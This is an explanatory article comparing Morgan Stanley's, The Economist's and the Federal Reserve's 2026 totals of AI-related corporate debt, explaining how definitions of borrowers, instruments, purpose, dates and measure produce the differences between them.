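# How much have companies borrowed for AI in 2026? The competing totals compared

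## What a total of AI-related debt has to decide

AI-related debt is money that companies borrow to build, equip and power the data centers that run artificial intelligence. The borrowers range from Microsoft and Alphabet to legal entities that own a single site. Some sell bonds to the public, while others borrow from banks, insurers or investment funds on terms that outsiders rarely see. There is no standard definition of this debt, so banks, newspapers and central banks each use their own definition and publish their own totals.

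In October 2026 those totals were far apart. Morgan Stanley, a US investment bank, counted $466 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide through September. The Economist put new borrowing in 2026 at about $850 billion, and all the debt on the same companies' balance sheets at more than $3 trillion, in an article that Texty.org.ua translated into Ukrainian as *Штучний інтелект у боргах. Інвестори побоюються обвалу ринку ШІ* (2026). In November the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its own figure, which *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives as more than $680 billion by October. Totals can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars without anyone miscounting, because "AI debt" can mean several quite different things.

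### Why AI companies borrow, and which companies they are

Until recently, the largest technology companies carried less debt than other US companies and paid for expansion from operating cash flow, the money their existing businesses bring in. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a kind of central bank for central banks, found this approach near its limit because capital spending at five of these companies had overtaken free cash flow, the cash left over after that spending. A company in that position can still cover its spending from its own cash. By October, though, The Economist judged that AI investment had outgrown what the companies' other businesses could fund. The companies could sell new shares, but Aldasoro and colleagues thought this a poor option because the share prices of AI companies swing widely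 and new stock dilutes the existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over the long life of a data center. The bank JPMorgan Chase expects AI to need about $5.5 trillion of capital investment by 2030, with three quarters of it coming from debt.

The best-known borrowers are the hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. The core four are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but the full list varies by source. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) includes Oracle, a software company turned cloud provider, and some counts also include SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which has a fast-growing cloud business. According to the summary of the Federal Reserve's account in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), strong cash flow limited the hyperscalers' need for debt at least until this year.

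Neoclouds, the newer and usually indebted companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power for AI, never had that cushion. The Economist found that only two of the ten with listed shares make a profit. Its total also covers chipmakers such as Nvidia, other suppliers of data center equipment, and US power companies that have to invest to meet the industry's demand for electricity. How far down this chain to count is a matter of judgment, because a utility that borrows to build power lines for a data center is serving AI but might well have borrowed for other customers too.

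Companies also finance AI projects through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate legal entities that each own one project and borrow for it. Typically a developer or an investment fund puts up some equity, the SPV borrows the rest, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease whose rent pays the lenders. The largest example in Bloomberg Law's guide to AI debt, *AI’s $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (2026, reprinted by Carrier Management), is a deal nicknamed Beignet, which pays for a Meta data center campus in Louisiana. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt for it, and the investment firm Blue Owl supplied about $2.5 billion of equity. Blue Owl owns 80% of the facility and Meta owns 20%. The debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet, although Meta supports it through the lease and a guarantee of the facility's residual value. BIS calls such arrangements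 "shadow borrowing".

### The forms the debt takes

A bond is a loan split into tradable pieces that many investors can buy. Credit ratings sort bonds into two main classes, investment grade and high yield ("junk"). Junk issuers pay more interest because they are more likely to default. In 2025, the investment-grade companies in the Bloomberg guide paid roughly 4% to 4.5% on five-year notes, while issuers of junk bonds for new data centers paid around 7% to 9%. The holder of a convertible bond can typically exchange it for shares if the share price reaches a set level, and accepts less interest in return. CoreWeave sold $2.25 billion of convertibles at 1.75% in 2025, when its ordinary bonds cost it about 9%. Once a convertible is exchanged for shares, the company no longer has to repay it.

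Much of the construction money comes from bank loans. In project finance, a group of banks lends to an SPV for about three to five years while the data center is built, and expects other lenders to refinance the loan once tenants are paying rent. Those later lenders may buy asset-backed securities (ABS) or commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which pay investors out of the income from specific assets or commercial buildings, here mostly data center rents. Insurers prefer private placements, debt they buy directly and hold for many years. US law offers two main ways to sell debt without public registration. Rule 144A lets large institutions resell the debt among themselves, which makes it much easier to track than private placements made under Section 4(a)(2).

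Private credit consists of loans that funds and insurers make directly, outside the public bond markets. The lender negotiates terms with the borrower and usually keeps the loan until it matures, so the loan has no market price and often leaves little public record.

Companies also have off-balance-sheet commitments, which are contractual obligations they do not record as debt, such as a guarantee or a lease that has not yet begun. The Federal Reserve puts these commitments above $3 trillion at seven large technology companies and, as Lichtenberg notes, warns that they are "not directly comparable" with debt.

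### Five choices behind every tally

Anyone adding up AI debt has to decide which borrowers and instruments to include, whether the money must be meant for AI, which dates to cover, and whether to measure new borrowing or debt outstanding. Published totals rarely come with an explanation of all five choices.

The list of borrowers often comes from an outside database. To measure private credit, Aldasoro and colleagues took every company that the data provider PitchBook files under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". This is a reasonable shortcut, but it includes cloud companies with little AI business and leaves out most of the power companies that The Economist includes. The two approaches could therefore produce different totals even with perfect records of every loan.

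The usual risk in choosing which debt instruments to count is leaving some out. The Bloomberg guide estimated that AI-related borrowing in 2025 was at least $200 billion, and said this was probably an undercount because many deals are private. Its figures for individual markets support this. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle sold $93 billion of investment-grade bonds in the United States, and project lenders made about $170 billion of data center loans. Together these come to about $263 billion, although some of the loans may have paid for ordinary cloud computing. A tally of dollar bonds would also miss about 30% of the bonds that the four hyperscalers and Oracle sold in 2026, which were in other currencies, according to The Economist. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes AI financing as still opaque, partly because the companies own stakes in one another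 and buy one another's products.

Purpose is the hardest of the five to determine. When a hyperscaler sells a bond for its general needs, the proceeds mix with its revenue from advertising or software. If the company then builds a data center and buys back some of its shares, no accountant can show which of the two the bond paid for. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting everything that AI companies borrow, but the total will then include debt that has nothing to do with AI. Project debt is easier to trace because the lender knows which data center the money is for, but that data center may not be used for AI. JPMorgan's head of CMBS research told Bloomberg that the ABS and CMBS markets had mostly financed sites for traditional cloud services.

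Moving the cut-off date by a few weeks can noticeably change a total for 2026. Alphabet, for example, sold $32 billion of bonds in February alone. The total also depends on when construction loans are counted. A bank may commit the full amount at signing while the developer draws the money over several years, so a count can include the whole loan at signing or add the money as it is drawn.

The last choice is between three measures that people often run together:

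- **Issuance** is the face value of debt newly sold or borrowed in a period, before subtracting repayments.
- **Net borrowing** is issuance minus repayments in the same period.
- **Debt outstanding** is what borrowers owe on a given date, whenever and for whatever purpose they borrowed it.

Refinancing counts as issuance even when it doesn't increase the amount a company owes. CoreWeave sold $3.75 billion of high-yield bonds in 2025 to refinance existing debt. All of that counts as issuance, but whatever part replaced old debt did not increase what CoreWeave owed. The same thing will happen on a larger scale as construction loans come due. A banker at Sumitomo Mitsui described to Bloomberg a $10 billion project with ten buildings, whose owner could refinance $1 billion at a time as each building opened. Once the last one opened, the project would have generated $20 billion of issuance but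 would still owe about $10 billion.

Debt outstanding accumulates over many years of borrowing. In the private credit data that Aldasoro and colleagues used, funds made just over $40 billion of new loans to AI companies in 2025, and the loans outstanding came to more than $200 billion. A headline writer could call either figure "private credit's AI lending". The $3 trillion figure is even easier to misread, because it is used for at least three different quantities: the balance-sheet debt in The Economist's count, the off-balance-sheet commitments in the Federal Reserve's, and the minimum cost of the data center boom in forecasts from Morgan Stanley and the rating agency Moody's. The forecasts are of spending, only part of which will come from debt.

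### One company, five totals

A hypothetical example shows how much the total depends on these choices. Suppose a cloud company owes $20 billion on January 1. In March it sells a $10 billion bond and uses $4 billion to repay old debt, $3 billion to build data centers and $3 billion to buy back its own shares. In November an SPV borrows another $5 billion to build a data center that the company has agreed to rent and whose value it guarantees. There is no other borrowing or repayment that year.

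| What the analyst counts | Sum, in billions | "AI debt" |
|---|---|---|
| Bond proceeds that the company spends on data centers | 3 | $3 billion |
| The company's net borrowing | 10 − 4 | $6 billion |
| The company's issuance | 10 | $10 billion |
| Issuance by the company and the SPV | 10 + 5 | $15 billion |
| Debt outstanding at the company and the SPV on December 31 | 20 + 10 − 4 + 5 | $31 billion |

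Every line is correct, and the largest figure is about ten times the smallest. Other combinations are just as defensible, such as net borrowing including the SPV ($11 billion) or the company's own debt at the end of the year ($26 billion). An analyst who stopped counting in September would miss the SPV's loan and report $10 billion under a rule that gives $15 billion by December.

The $3 billion is probably the weakest measure of AI borrowing, though it looks like the purest. The company could have paid for the share buybacks out of its profits and put that part of the bond into data centers, which would double the figure to $6 billion without changing what the company owns or owes. The rule also leaves out the SPV's $5 billion, the only borrowing in the example that lenders provided solely for a data center.

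A bond fund manager who wants to know how much new debt investors had to absorb needs the $10 billion figure, or the $15 billion figure if the fund also buys SPV debt. Someone judging whether the company can pay its creditors would start from the $26 billion it owes directly, then ask how likely it is to have to cover the SPV's $5 billion as well. Adding the company's future rent to the combined $31 billion would count much of the same obligation twice, because the SPV repays its lenders from that rent.

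The choice of measure affects the growth rate of debt even more than the amount. If the company sold $2 billion of bonds the year before, its issuance rose fivefold, while the debt on its own balance sheet grew by 30%.

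## Morgan Stanley's $466 billion

Morgan Stanley's strategists put worldwide AI-related debt issuance at $466 billion for January to September 2026, more than twice the bank's total of $216 billion for all of 2025. 高 reported both figures in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

A second comparison figure, $101 billion for the first nine months of 2025, circulated with the $466 billion in October. It is the one headline number here without a named source. 高 does not give it, and neither does Ajmera (2026) in *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026*, a Reuters report on the bank's count at the end of May. But it is probably right, because it fits what they do report. According to 高, most of 2025's issuance came in the fourth quarter, which puts the first nine months below $108 billion. Ajmera gives $236 billion for January to May 2026,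 four times as much as in the same months of 2025, so the bank must have counted about $59 billion by the end of May 2025. That leaves about $42 billion for the next four months, which is a believable pace.

If that figure is right, issuance rose about 4.6-fold in a year, largely because the boom only started in late 2025. The core four hyperscalers sold about $132 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, reportedly roughly 25 times the year-earlier amount, which implies they had sold only about $5 billion by September 2025. Their big bond sales began the following month, when Meta raised $30 billion in a single sale. Total issuance was about $115 billion in the last quarter of 2025 ($216 billion for the year minus $101 billion through September), more than in the nine months before it. For 2026 as a whole to show the same 4.6-fold growth, companies would have had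 to issue more than $500 billion between October and December, which nobody expected.

### From January to September

The bank's two totals for 2026, together with the monthly figures that 高 reports, give a rough path through the year.

| Period in 2026 | Issuance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | $236 billion | Ajmera |
| June | $113 billion | 高 |
| July and August together | about $94 billion | what remains |
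| September | about $23 billion | 高 |
| January to September | $466 billion | 高 |

About $230 billion, or half of the nine-month total, came in the four months from June, and June alone supplied nearly a quarter of the nine-month total. Issuance then fell every month, so July must have brought in at least $47 billion and August no more than that. September was the second-lowest month of the year, so the lowest must have come before June, and the other four months between January and May must have averaged more than $53 billion. AI borrowing was uneven well before the autumn, because a single hyperscaler can sell $30 billion of bonds in a day or two and then sell none for months.

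The subtraction uses figures from two reports, so revisions made between them could make the result wrong. Some deals, especially private ones, come to light late. If Morgan Stanley found another $10 billion of spring deals over the summer, the $466 billion would include them, and the true figure for June to September would be $220 billion.

There are signs of such revisions. A short news item, 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), gives $226 billion for 2025 and $115 billion for June, both slightly above Morgan Stanley's figures. It does not identify who compiled its figures, so they could come from a different count. But the gaps are small and the peak falls in the same month, so the figures more likely come from a later edition of the bank's own series. In that case, the estimate for the last quarter of 2025 could also be too low, by as much as $10 billion.

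### Which parts overlap

Published accounts break down only some of the $466 billion, and several of the parts overlap. The largest part is the roughly $254 billion that six companies, the core four plus Oracle and SpaceX, issued in all currencies. It includes the core four's $132 billion and about $72 billion that the hyperscalers raised in currencies other than the dollar, so adding either number to the $254 billion would count the same bonds twice.

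It is less clear whether the $132 billion and the $72 billion overlap. 高 contrasts the $132 billion with a wider measure that includes other currencies, which suggests that the $132 billion covers only dollar bonds. If so, the two figures don't overlap, and the remaining $50 billion or so is what Oracle and SpaceX sold in dollars. That amount is plausible because Oracle alone could account for more than half of it in one month. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* mentions that Alphabet and Oracle together issued nearly $60 billion in February, and Alphabet's share was $32 billion.

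The $72 billion is a recent development. In 2025 the hyperscalers sold bonds in US dollars and euros. In 2026 they added Canadian and Australian dollars, sterling, Swiss francs and yen, partly to find investors who did not already hold much of their debt. Bonds in these currencies made up 28% of what the six companies issued.

Everyone else accounts for about $212 billion, or 45% of the total. Asset-backed debt is a surprisingly small part of this. Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist quoted in 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), put the year's data center ABS and CMBS at about $22 billion in October, barely level with the same point in 2025. The bank expected $25 billion to $30 billion for the full year, with $5 billion to $10 billion still to come in the last quarter.

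| Part of the total | Amount | How it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Six hyperscalers, all currencies | about $254 billion | contains the next two rows |
| Core four, investment-grade bonds | about $132 billion | inside the $254 billion |
| Hyperscaler debt not in dollars | about $72 billion | inside the $254 billion |
| Data center ABS and CMBS | about $22 billion | separate from the $254 billion |
| All other borrowers and instruments | about $190 billion | what remains |

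The last row is uncomfortably large. It must include high-yield bonds from neoclouds and data center developers, loans to similar companies, and probably investment-grade bonds from SPVs. The accounts name only a few of the deals, including a high-yield bond sale of about $10 billion in September by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group.

Morgan Stanley says that secured debt, which gives lenders a claim on specific assets, makes up about 30% of AI-related debt. If that share applies to the $466 billion, secured debt comes to about $140 billion, more than six times the ABS and CMBS total. Hyperscalers normally borrow without pledging assets, so other borrowers would owe most of the $140 billion, as loans and project bonds. But the bank may have meant 30% of debt outstanding, in which case the share can't be applied to the $466 billion.

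### What the count takes in

Morgan Stanley's total is clear on only two of the five choices behind any tally, the measure and the dates. Outsiders have to infer from examples which borrowers, instruments and uses of the money it counts.

The count includes at least some loans. According to 高, September's total included about $14 billion of leveraged finance, which means high-yield bonds plus loans to companies with similarly weak credit. Part of this was a loan of about $500 million to Crusoe, which runs AI data centers. Investors other than banks often buy such loans, so analysts can track them much as they track bonds.

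Morgan Stanley must leave out a large share of the construction loans that banks make to data center projects. Even without high-yield bonds or asset-backed securities, the hyperscaler bonds and project loans for 2025 in Bloomberg Law's guide come to about $263 billion, which is $47 billion more than Morgan Stanley's total for that year. Morgan Stanley may exclude loans that banks keep on their own books, loans for sites that it does not consider AI-related, or both.

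Morgan Stanley's total probably includes some private credit. 金融界's November item ranks investment grade, high yield, leveraged loans and private debt in that order of size. If the item's numbers are Morgan Stanley's, the bank counts some private deals, but no account gives an amount. The missing amount could matter, because the new private credit loans that Aldasoro and colleagues found for 2025 equal nearly a fifth of the bank's total for that year.

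Chip debt can mean either borrowing by a cloud company against chips it has bought or bonds sold by a chipmaker such as Nvidia. Ajmera's summary of the June report refers to "financing for chip companies", but the deals it describes are short-term and the borrower repays them in full over their life, which sounds more like lending against chips. 高 lists chip financing among the secured assets in much the same terms. The trading website NiftyTrader says the bank's forecast for 2026 includes "chip firms", along with project finance and structured vehicles, but it doesn't quote the bank. The count therefore probably includes lending against chips, but it may or may not include chipmakers' ordinary bonds.

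Power companies do not appear as borrowers in any of these accounts. Electricity comes up only as something data center developers struggle to get. The Economist includes power companies in its total, but there is no sign that Morgan Stanley does.

Morgan Stanley also has not disclosed what borrowed money must be used for to count toward its total. The inclusion of SoftBank suggests a broad rule, since SoftBank mainly invests in technology companies and might use the money to buy shares instead of building anything. As far as these accounts show, the bank has not publicly explained how it treats bonds that refinance old debt, or whether it counts a loan when the lender commits the money or when the borrower draws it.

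### Why issuance fell in September

AI-related issuance worldwide dropped to $23 billion that month, and two sales made up about two-thirds of it. Amazon raised £4.25 billion in sterling, worth $5 billion to $6 billion at the exchange rates of recent years, and SoftBank sold its $10 billion of high-yield bonds. All other sales came to only $7 billion or $8 billion. No company sold an AI-related investment-grade bond in the United States that month.

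Morgan Stanley called this a pause rather than a retreat, and ruled out weaker businesses and a shortage of capital as the cause. Its first explanation was that the hyperscalers had done much of their borrowing by the end of a busy summer and were trying to sell debt at regular intervals instead of selling too much at once.

The bank's second explanation was the difficulty of building data centers. Developers need permits, electricity and the consent of local politicians, constraints that the bank's strategists sum up as "people, power and politics". These constraints are now delaying projects, which also delays borrowing, because few lenders will finance a site that might never get a grid connection.

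Interest rates were the third reason, and they hurt projects more than large companies. Data center owners usually fix their rents in long leases, so they cannot raise them when borrowing becomes more expensive. Campbell said the highest-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and close to 7% by October. On $1 billion of debt, that adds roughly $20 million a year in interest. Many deals that made sense in the spring had to be renegotiated. But the bank considered the strongest hyperscalers "largely insensitive" to higher rates, because debt still cost them less than selling shares and they expected high returns on what they built.

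Timing explains the missing hyperscaler bonds, while construction delays and interest rates explain the scarcity of project deals. If the bank was right, the hyperscalers would soon return to the bond market, even if other borrowers held back.

October largely bore this out. Leveraged finance raised only $5 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *摩根士丹利示警AI杠杆融资持续低迷 10月发行仅50亿美元* (2026), a report on the bank's November update. All of it went to one company, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, a neocloud that had to pay more than 11% on its loan. The strongest borrowers, the technology giants, still raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone. "Pause" was a fair description for the hyperscalers but too hopeful for the weaker borrowers, whose issuance the bank expected in November to stay low until the end of the year.

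### The forecast of nearly $570 billion

In June the bank forecast nearly $570 billion of AI-related issuance for 2026. Ajmera reports that the bank expected borrowing to speed up in the second half, as the hyperscalers prepared for more than $1 trillion of capital spending in 2027. But companies had averaged about $47 billion a month from January to May, so reaching $570 billion required only a slight increase, to about $48 billion a month for the rest of the year.

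Companies then issued $113 billion in June, more than twice the monthly average needed to meet the forecast. By the end of September the total had reached 82% of the forecast. Meeting it would take about $104 billion more in the last quarter, slightly less than was issued in the same quarter of 2025. That was well within reach but not certain, since three months at September's pace would have brought the year's total to only $535 billion. According to 高, the bank expected issuance to recover from September's level, but without the concentrated burst of late 2025.

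The strategists expected more borrowing because they forecast that the six hyperscalers would spend about $1.4 trillion on capital projects in 2027, while other analysts expected $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The companies were about to report their third-quarter results, and any increase in their spending plans would soon require more borrowing. 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* quotes a Morgan Stanley banker, Matteo Benedetto, who called November one of the busiest months of the year for company bonds and a chance to raise money early.

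The November update covered only leveraged finance, and no newer overall total seems to have appeared under the bank's name by early December. The closest figure is the $599 billion in 金融界's item, which covers the year to late November and includes $80 billion from November. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes the same number only to "a market estimate".

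If the $599 billion total is from Morgan Stanley's series, borrowers passed the June forecast more than a month early. Subtracting November's $80 billion leaves $519 billion at the end of October, so companies borrowed about $53 billion that month, more than twice September's amount. Revisions to earlier months would lower that figure a little. Only $5 billion of it was leveraged finance, which would mean that stronger borrowers did nearly all of October's borrowing. This fits the bank's October outlook well, which is another reason to suspect that the $599 billion comes from Morgan Stanley. That is still an inference, and $466 billion remains the last overall total that anyone can firmly attribute to the bank.

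Morgan Stanley had earlier forecast more than $30 billion of data center securitizations in 2026, a rise of nearly 50%, according to Cambridge Associates. By the autumn, the bank had cut this forecast to between $25 billion and $30 billion. The total grew faster than its strategists expected even though securitization, one of the main ways of financing finished buildings, fell short.

### A counter that also sells the debt

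Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging the kind of debt it counts. According to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives, it led or co-led about $65 billion of corporate bond deals for data centers and other AI investments between October and mid-December 2025, more than any other large US bank. These included the Beignet deal for Meta's Louisiana campus and junk bonds for the cryptocurrency miners TeraWulf and Cipher. The bank made the miners' bonds easier to sell by securing a financial backstop from Google. It also helped manage Meta's own $30 billion bond sale.

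That $65 billion is more than half of the roughly $115 billion that Morgan Stanley's figures imply for the whole of that quarter. The comparison is loose, because Bloomberg used its own definition and a co-led deal counts in full for each bank that led it, but it suggests how closely the bank is involved in this market. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Tops Investment-Banking Forecast on Debt Haul* (2026) reported that the bank's revenue from underwriting debt of all kinds nearly doubled in the same quarter, to $785 million.

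Morgan Stanley's closeness to the deals is partly an advantage, since a bank that arranges private deals hears about more of them than an outsider would. The total would also be hard to inflate, because most of the large bonds are public and a rival could spot the error. The bank's judgments, such as calling September a pause, are more open to bias, because an underwriter would like investors to believe that demand will come back.

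However, the bank's record in 2026 does not look like simple promotion. Its June forecast was probably too low. In November it warned that riskier AI borrowers would face a higher bar for new deals, although it had helped open the junk bond market to such companies a year earlier.

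## The Economist's $850 billion and $3 trillion

Morgan Stanley added up debt sales. The Economist seems to have chosen a set of companies and added up what each had borrowed, which brings in far more debt. Its article of October 18, 2026, *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous*, opens with CoreWeave, whose bonds by then yielded 15%, but listed neoclouds like CoreWeave owe only about 3% of the $3 trillion total. Power companies owe much more, and including them probably affects both of The Economist's totals more than any other choice it made.

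### The borrowers with figures of their own

About two-thirds of the $850 billion in new borrowing comes from borrowers for which The Economist gives an amount.

| Borrowers | New borrowing in 2026 | Share of $850 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Core four hyperscalers | $214 billion | 25% |
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | $84 billion | 10% |
| Data center SPVs | $79 billion | 9% |
| SpaceX | $65 billion | 8% |
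| Neoclouds | $57 billion | 7% |
| Oracle | $25 billion | 3% |
| SoftBank | about $25 billion | 3% |
| Subtotal | about $549 billion | 65% |
| Other equipment suppliers and US power companies | about $300 billion | 35% |

The last row is what remains after subtraction. SoftBank's figure is approximate because The Economist says only that the company borrowed about as much as Oracle.

The core four borrowed $83 billion in all of 2025, so their monthly pace more than tripled. They did not need all that money for construction. *美国AI巨头债务激增背后的经济隐忧*, by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), cites Reuters data showing that these four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. The shortfall was $14 billion, but the five companies had borrowed about $239 billion by mid-October. Most of the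 borrowed money must have stayed in the bank or gone to other uses, such as dividends, share buybacks, repaying old debt and buying stakes in AI developers.

The Economist's figures for the core four, Oracle and SpaceX add up to $304 billion, while Morgan Stanley had $254 billion for the same six companies through September. The Economist's cut-off was two or three weeks later, but that is unlikely to explain the $50 billion gap, because the technology giants' next burst of bond sales came at the end of October, after the article appeared. BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality*, a report from a large US bank, gives an earlier total of $219 billion for hyperscalers and SpaceX in the first half of the year, in all currencies, which is consistent with both figures.

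Most of the gap probably comes from SpaceX. Morgan Stanley's figures leave about $50 billion for the dollar bonds of Oracle and SpaceX combined, whereas The Economist counts $90 billion of debt for the two. Oracle seems to have sold roughly its full $25 billion in February alone, so the extra borrowing is likely SpaceX's, perhaps in bank loans that Morgan Stanley leaves out. Refinancing could also have inflated The Economist's $65 billion figure for SpaceX. The Economist does not say whether it subtracted repayments, but it describes the $65 billion as debt that SpaceX issued, which suggests it did not.

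The $79 billion for SPVs, most of them joint ventures between cloud companies and financial institutions, is useful to include because a count of the cloud companies' own debt could miss it. The neocloud figure may be too low because it covers only the ten listed neoclouds, which together owe $100 billion, or nine times their annual revenue. It leaves out private companies, some of which borrow a great deal. *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar tech boom*, a 2025 article in The Economist, mentioned Fluidstack, a cloud startup that was borrowing heavily against its chips. The list also omits developers of AI models, such as OpenAI.

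Other parts are too high as a measure of borrowing for AI, because SpaceX launches rockets and satellites, and chipmakers also sell to makers of phones and cars.

### The $300 billion left over

The Economist gives no separate amounts for the equipment suppliers and power companies that make up the remaining $300 billion. It appears to count all of their borrowing, whatever the money was for. The article compares the $850 billion with what "the same group of companies" borrowed in 2023 and then gives the total debt on their balance sheets, which suggests that it added up company totals. The stronger evidence is that $300 billion is far more than these two groups could plausibly have borrowed for data centers alone.

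Equipment suppliers borrow little compared with other companies in the AI boom. *Beyond AI tech*, a November 2025 article by Hoffman for the debt news service 9fin, examines the industrial companies that JPMorgan had identified as exposed to AI. They sold $20 billion of bonds in each of 2023 and 2024, and only about $10 billion in 2025 up to mid-November. JPMorgan's list covers investment-grade companies in a US bond index, so it misses many foreign suppliers and probably some server makers. Even so, equipment suppliers would have had to increase their borrowing many times over to account for half of the $300 billion.

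Some of what they borrow has little connection with data centers. Caterpillar, one of the companies Hoffman names, has a lending arm that finances customers' purchases of its machines. That arm sold $1.3 billion of notes on February 18, 2026, according to Jiang (2026), who writes daily reports on the US bond market for Credit Flow Research. If The Economist's list includes Caterpillar and its lending arm, the $850 billion includes money borrowed to finance purchases of excavators.

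Most of the remainder therefore has to come from power companies.

### What power companies borrowed in 2026

A forecast from January gives a starting point. DeVries, Moglia and Espinosa Valdez (2026), in *Utility Credit Themes 2026*, expected US utilities to sell $150 billion of investment-grade debt during the year, up from $135 billion in 2025 and $120 billion in 2024. The three analysts work for CreditSights, a credit research firm, and they built the forecast in steps:

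- They expected utilities to spend $230 billion on capital projects.
- Utilities would pay for 55% of this from their own cash and 10% by selling shares, which left $81 billion to borrow.
- They would sell another $20 billion of hybrids, bonds that rating agencies treat as partly equity.
- They would need $32 billion to replace maturing debt.
- Power companies outside the industry association's spending figures would sell the last $17 billion.

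Early sales closely matched this forecast. On February 18, four utilities sold $5.2 billion of bonds, which Jiang put at 25% of the sector's issuance since January. That implies utilities had sold about $21 billion in the first seven weeks of 2026, or roughly $155 billion a year at that pace. If sales kept up with the CreditSights forecast, utilities had sold about $120 billion by mid-October.

Hoffman's figures are higher because 9fin defines utilities more broadly, including gas pipeline operators such as Enterprise Products. By that definition, utilities sold $162.5 billion in 2025 up to November 12, or about $149 billion in the first nine and a half months. With the 11% growth that CreditSights forecast for 2026, they would sell about $165 billion by mid-October. A more generous assumption is that utilities kept pace with the whole US investment-grade market, which BNY found had grown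 30% in the first half.

| Assumption | Utility bonds sold, January to mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| CreditSights forecast, spread evenly over the year | about $120 billion |
| 9fin's broader count for 2025, plus 11% | about $165 billion |
| 9fin's broader count for 2025, plus 30% | about $190 billion |

The actual total for the year could differ from these estimates, but none of them comes near $300 billion. Even if The Economist counted every bond that US utilities sold, and the equipment suppliers borrowed another $20 billion, between $90 billion and $160 billion would still be missing.

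Loans could fill much of that gap. In July the US Department of Energy agreed to lend AEP Texas, a utility, up to $3.26 billion for nearly 100 transmission projects (Patel, 2026, *DOE Closes $3.26 Billion Transmission Loan to AEP Texas*), which a tally of bonds would exclude. In late 2025, Duke Energy and Xcel Energy were reportedly considering private credit for part of their investment plans. Power producers with junk ratings also borrow outside the investment-grade market. The total may include data center landlords, although The Economist does not mention them. One such landlord, Equinix, planned to raise about $8 billion of new debt to expand, according to Hoffman.

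Short-term borrowing could also account for a lot of the total, and would make it less meaningful. Utilities commonly borrow for a few months to pay for construction, then sell long-term bonds to repay the loans, and a gross count would include both. Two of the four utilities that sold bonds on February 18, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and DTE Electric, said they would use part of the proceeds to repay such loans.

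### How much of it AI caused

A company-wide count includes debt raised for any purpose. PG&E, the California utility, raised $2.2 billion in its sale and planned to use $600 million to repay notes that were about to mature, and the rest for short-term debt and general corporate purposes. It did not list data centers among its stated purposes. If PG&E is on The Economist's list, the whole $2.2 billion presumably counts as AI debt.

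Utilities were already borrowing more each year before AI had much effect on electricity demand. *For Utilities, AI Poses Questions of Capacity and Affordability*, a report by the investment manager Neuberger Berman, found that the gap between the industry's spending and its cash flow had grown over ten years from about $50 billion to consistently more than $100 billion. Utilities were modernizing old plants and lines, partly to meet climate goals. The report forecast that they would sell more than $130 billion of bonds in 2025, including a little over $40 billion to replace maturing debt.

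One of two rough ways to estimate AI's share of utilities' borrowing is to count only the increase since 2024. CreditSights expected utilities to sell $30 billion more bonds in 2026 than they had two years earlier, or about $25 billion more by mid-October. This estimate could be too low, because data centers were already adding to utilities' spending in 2024, or too high, because construction costs and maturing debt would have increased borrowing anyway.

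The other method uses data centers' share of the growth in electricity demand. Neuberger Berman expected US demand to rise by about 130 gigawatts over five years, with 90 for data centers and 40 for factories and general electrification. That makes data centers' share about 69%. Under the CreditSights forecast, utilities would borrow $118 billion in 2026, excluding the $32 billion of refinancing. 69% of that is about $82 billion for the year, or $65 billion by mid-October. This is probably close to the upper limit, because it counts all new borrowing as a response to growth, when much of the money replaces worn-out equipment.

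So AI probably accounts for $25 billion to $65 billion of the roughly $120 billion, on the narrower definition, that utilities had borrowed through bonds by the time of the article. Adding this to the $549 billion from the listed borrowers gives about $575 billion to $615 billion. Including equipment suppliers would raise the total a little. Excluding what the hyperscalers borrowed for other purposes would lower it, perhaps by much more, but nobody can reliably separate that borrowing from borrowing for AI.

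There is good reason to treat a utility's bonds differently from a hyperscaler's, even though both borrow for mixed purposes. The core four hyperscalers borrowed more than two and a half times as much in under ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and the AI buildout is the obvious cause of such an abrupt change. Utilities mostly continued to borrow as they had before, though somewhat faster, with CreditSights expecting their issuance to rise by 11%.

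### Four times the borrowing of 2023

The Economist says its group of companies borrowed about four times as much in 2026 as in 2023, which implies a 2023 figure of a little over $210 billion. The 2026 figure stops in mid-October, so if the 2023 figure covers the whole year, the monthly pace rose about fivefold.

The big technology companies borrowed unusually little in 2023. Alphabet sold no bonds between 2020 and April 2025, as The Economist noted in its 2025 article, and the largest companies held more cash than debt. A return to ordinary corporate borrowing would have looked like rapid growth even without an AI boom. The list of companies also exaggerates the change, because a list chosen for importance to AI in 2026 includes neoclouds and SPVs that were tiny or did not exist in 2023 and leaves out companies that borrowed heavily that year for something else.

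Including power companies has the opposite effect. They sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2024, by CreditSights' count. If they sold around $100 billion in 2023, they accounted for nearly half of the group's borrowing that year. On that assumption, borrowing by the other companies rose more than sixfold, from about $110 billion in 2023 to around $700 billion in 2026. The Economist's inclusion of utilities therefore made AI debt look larger and its growth look slower.

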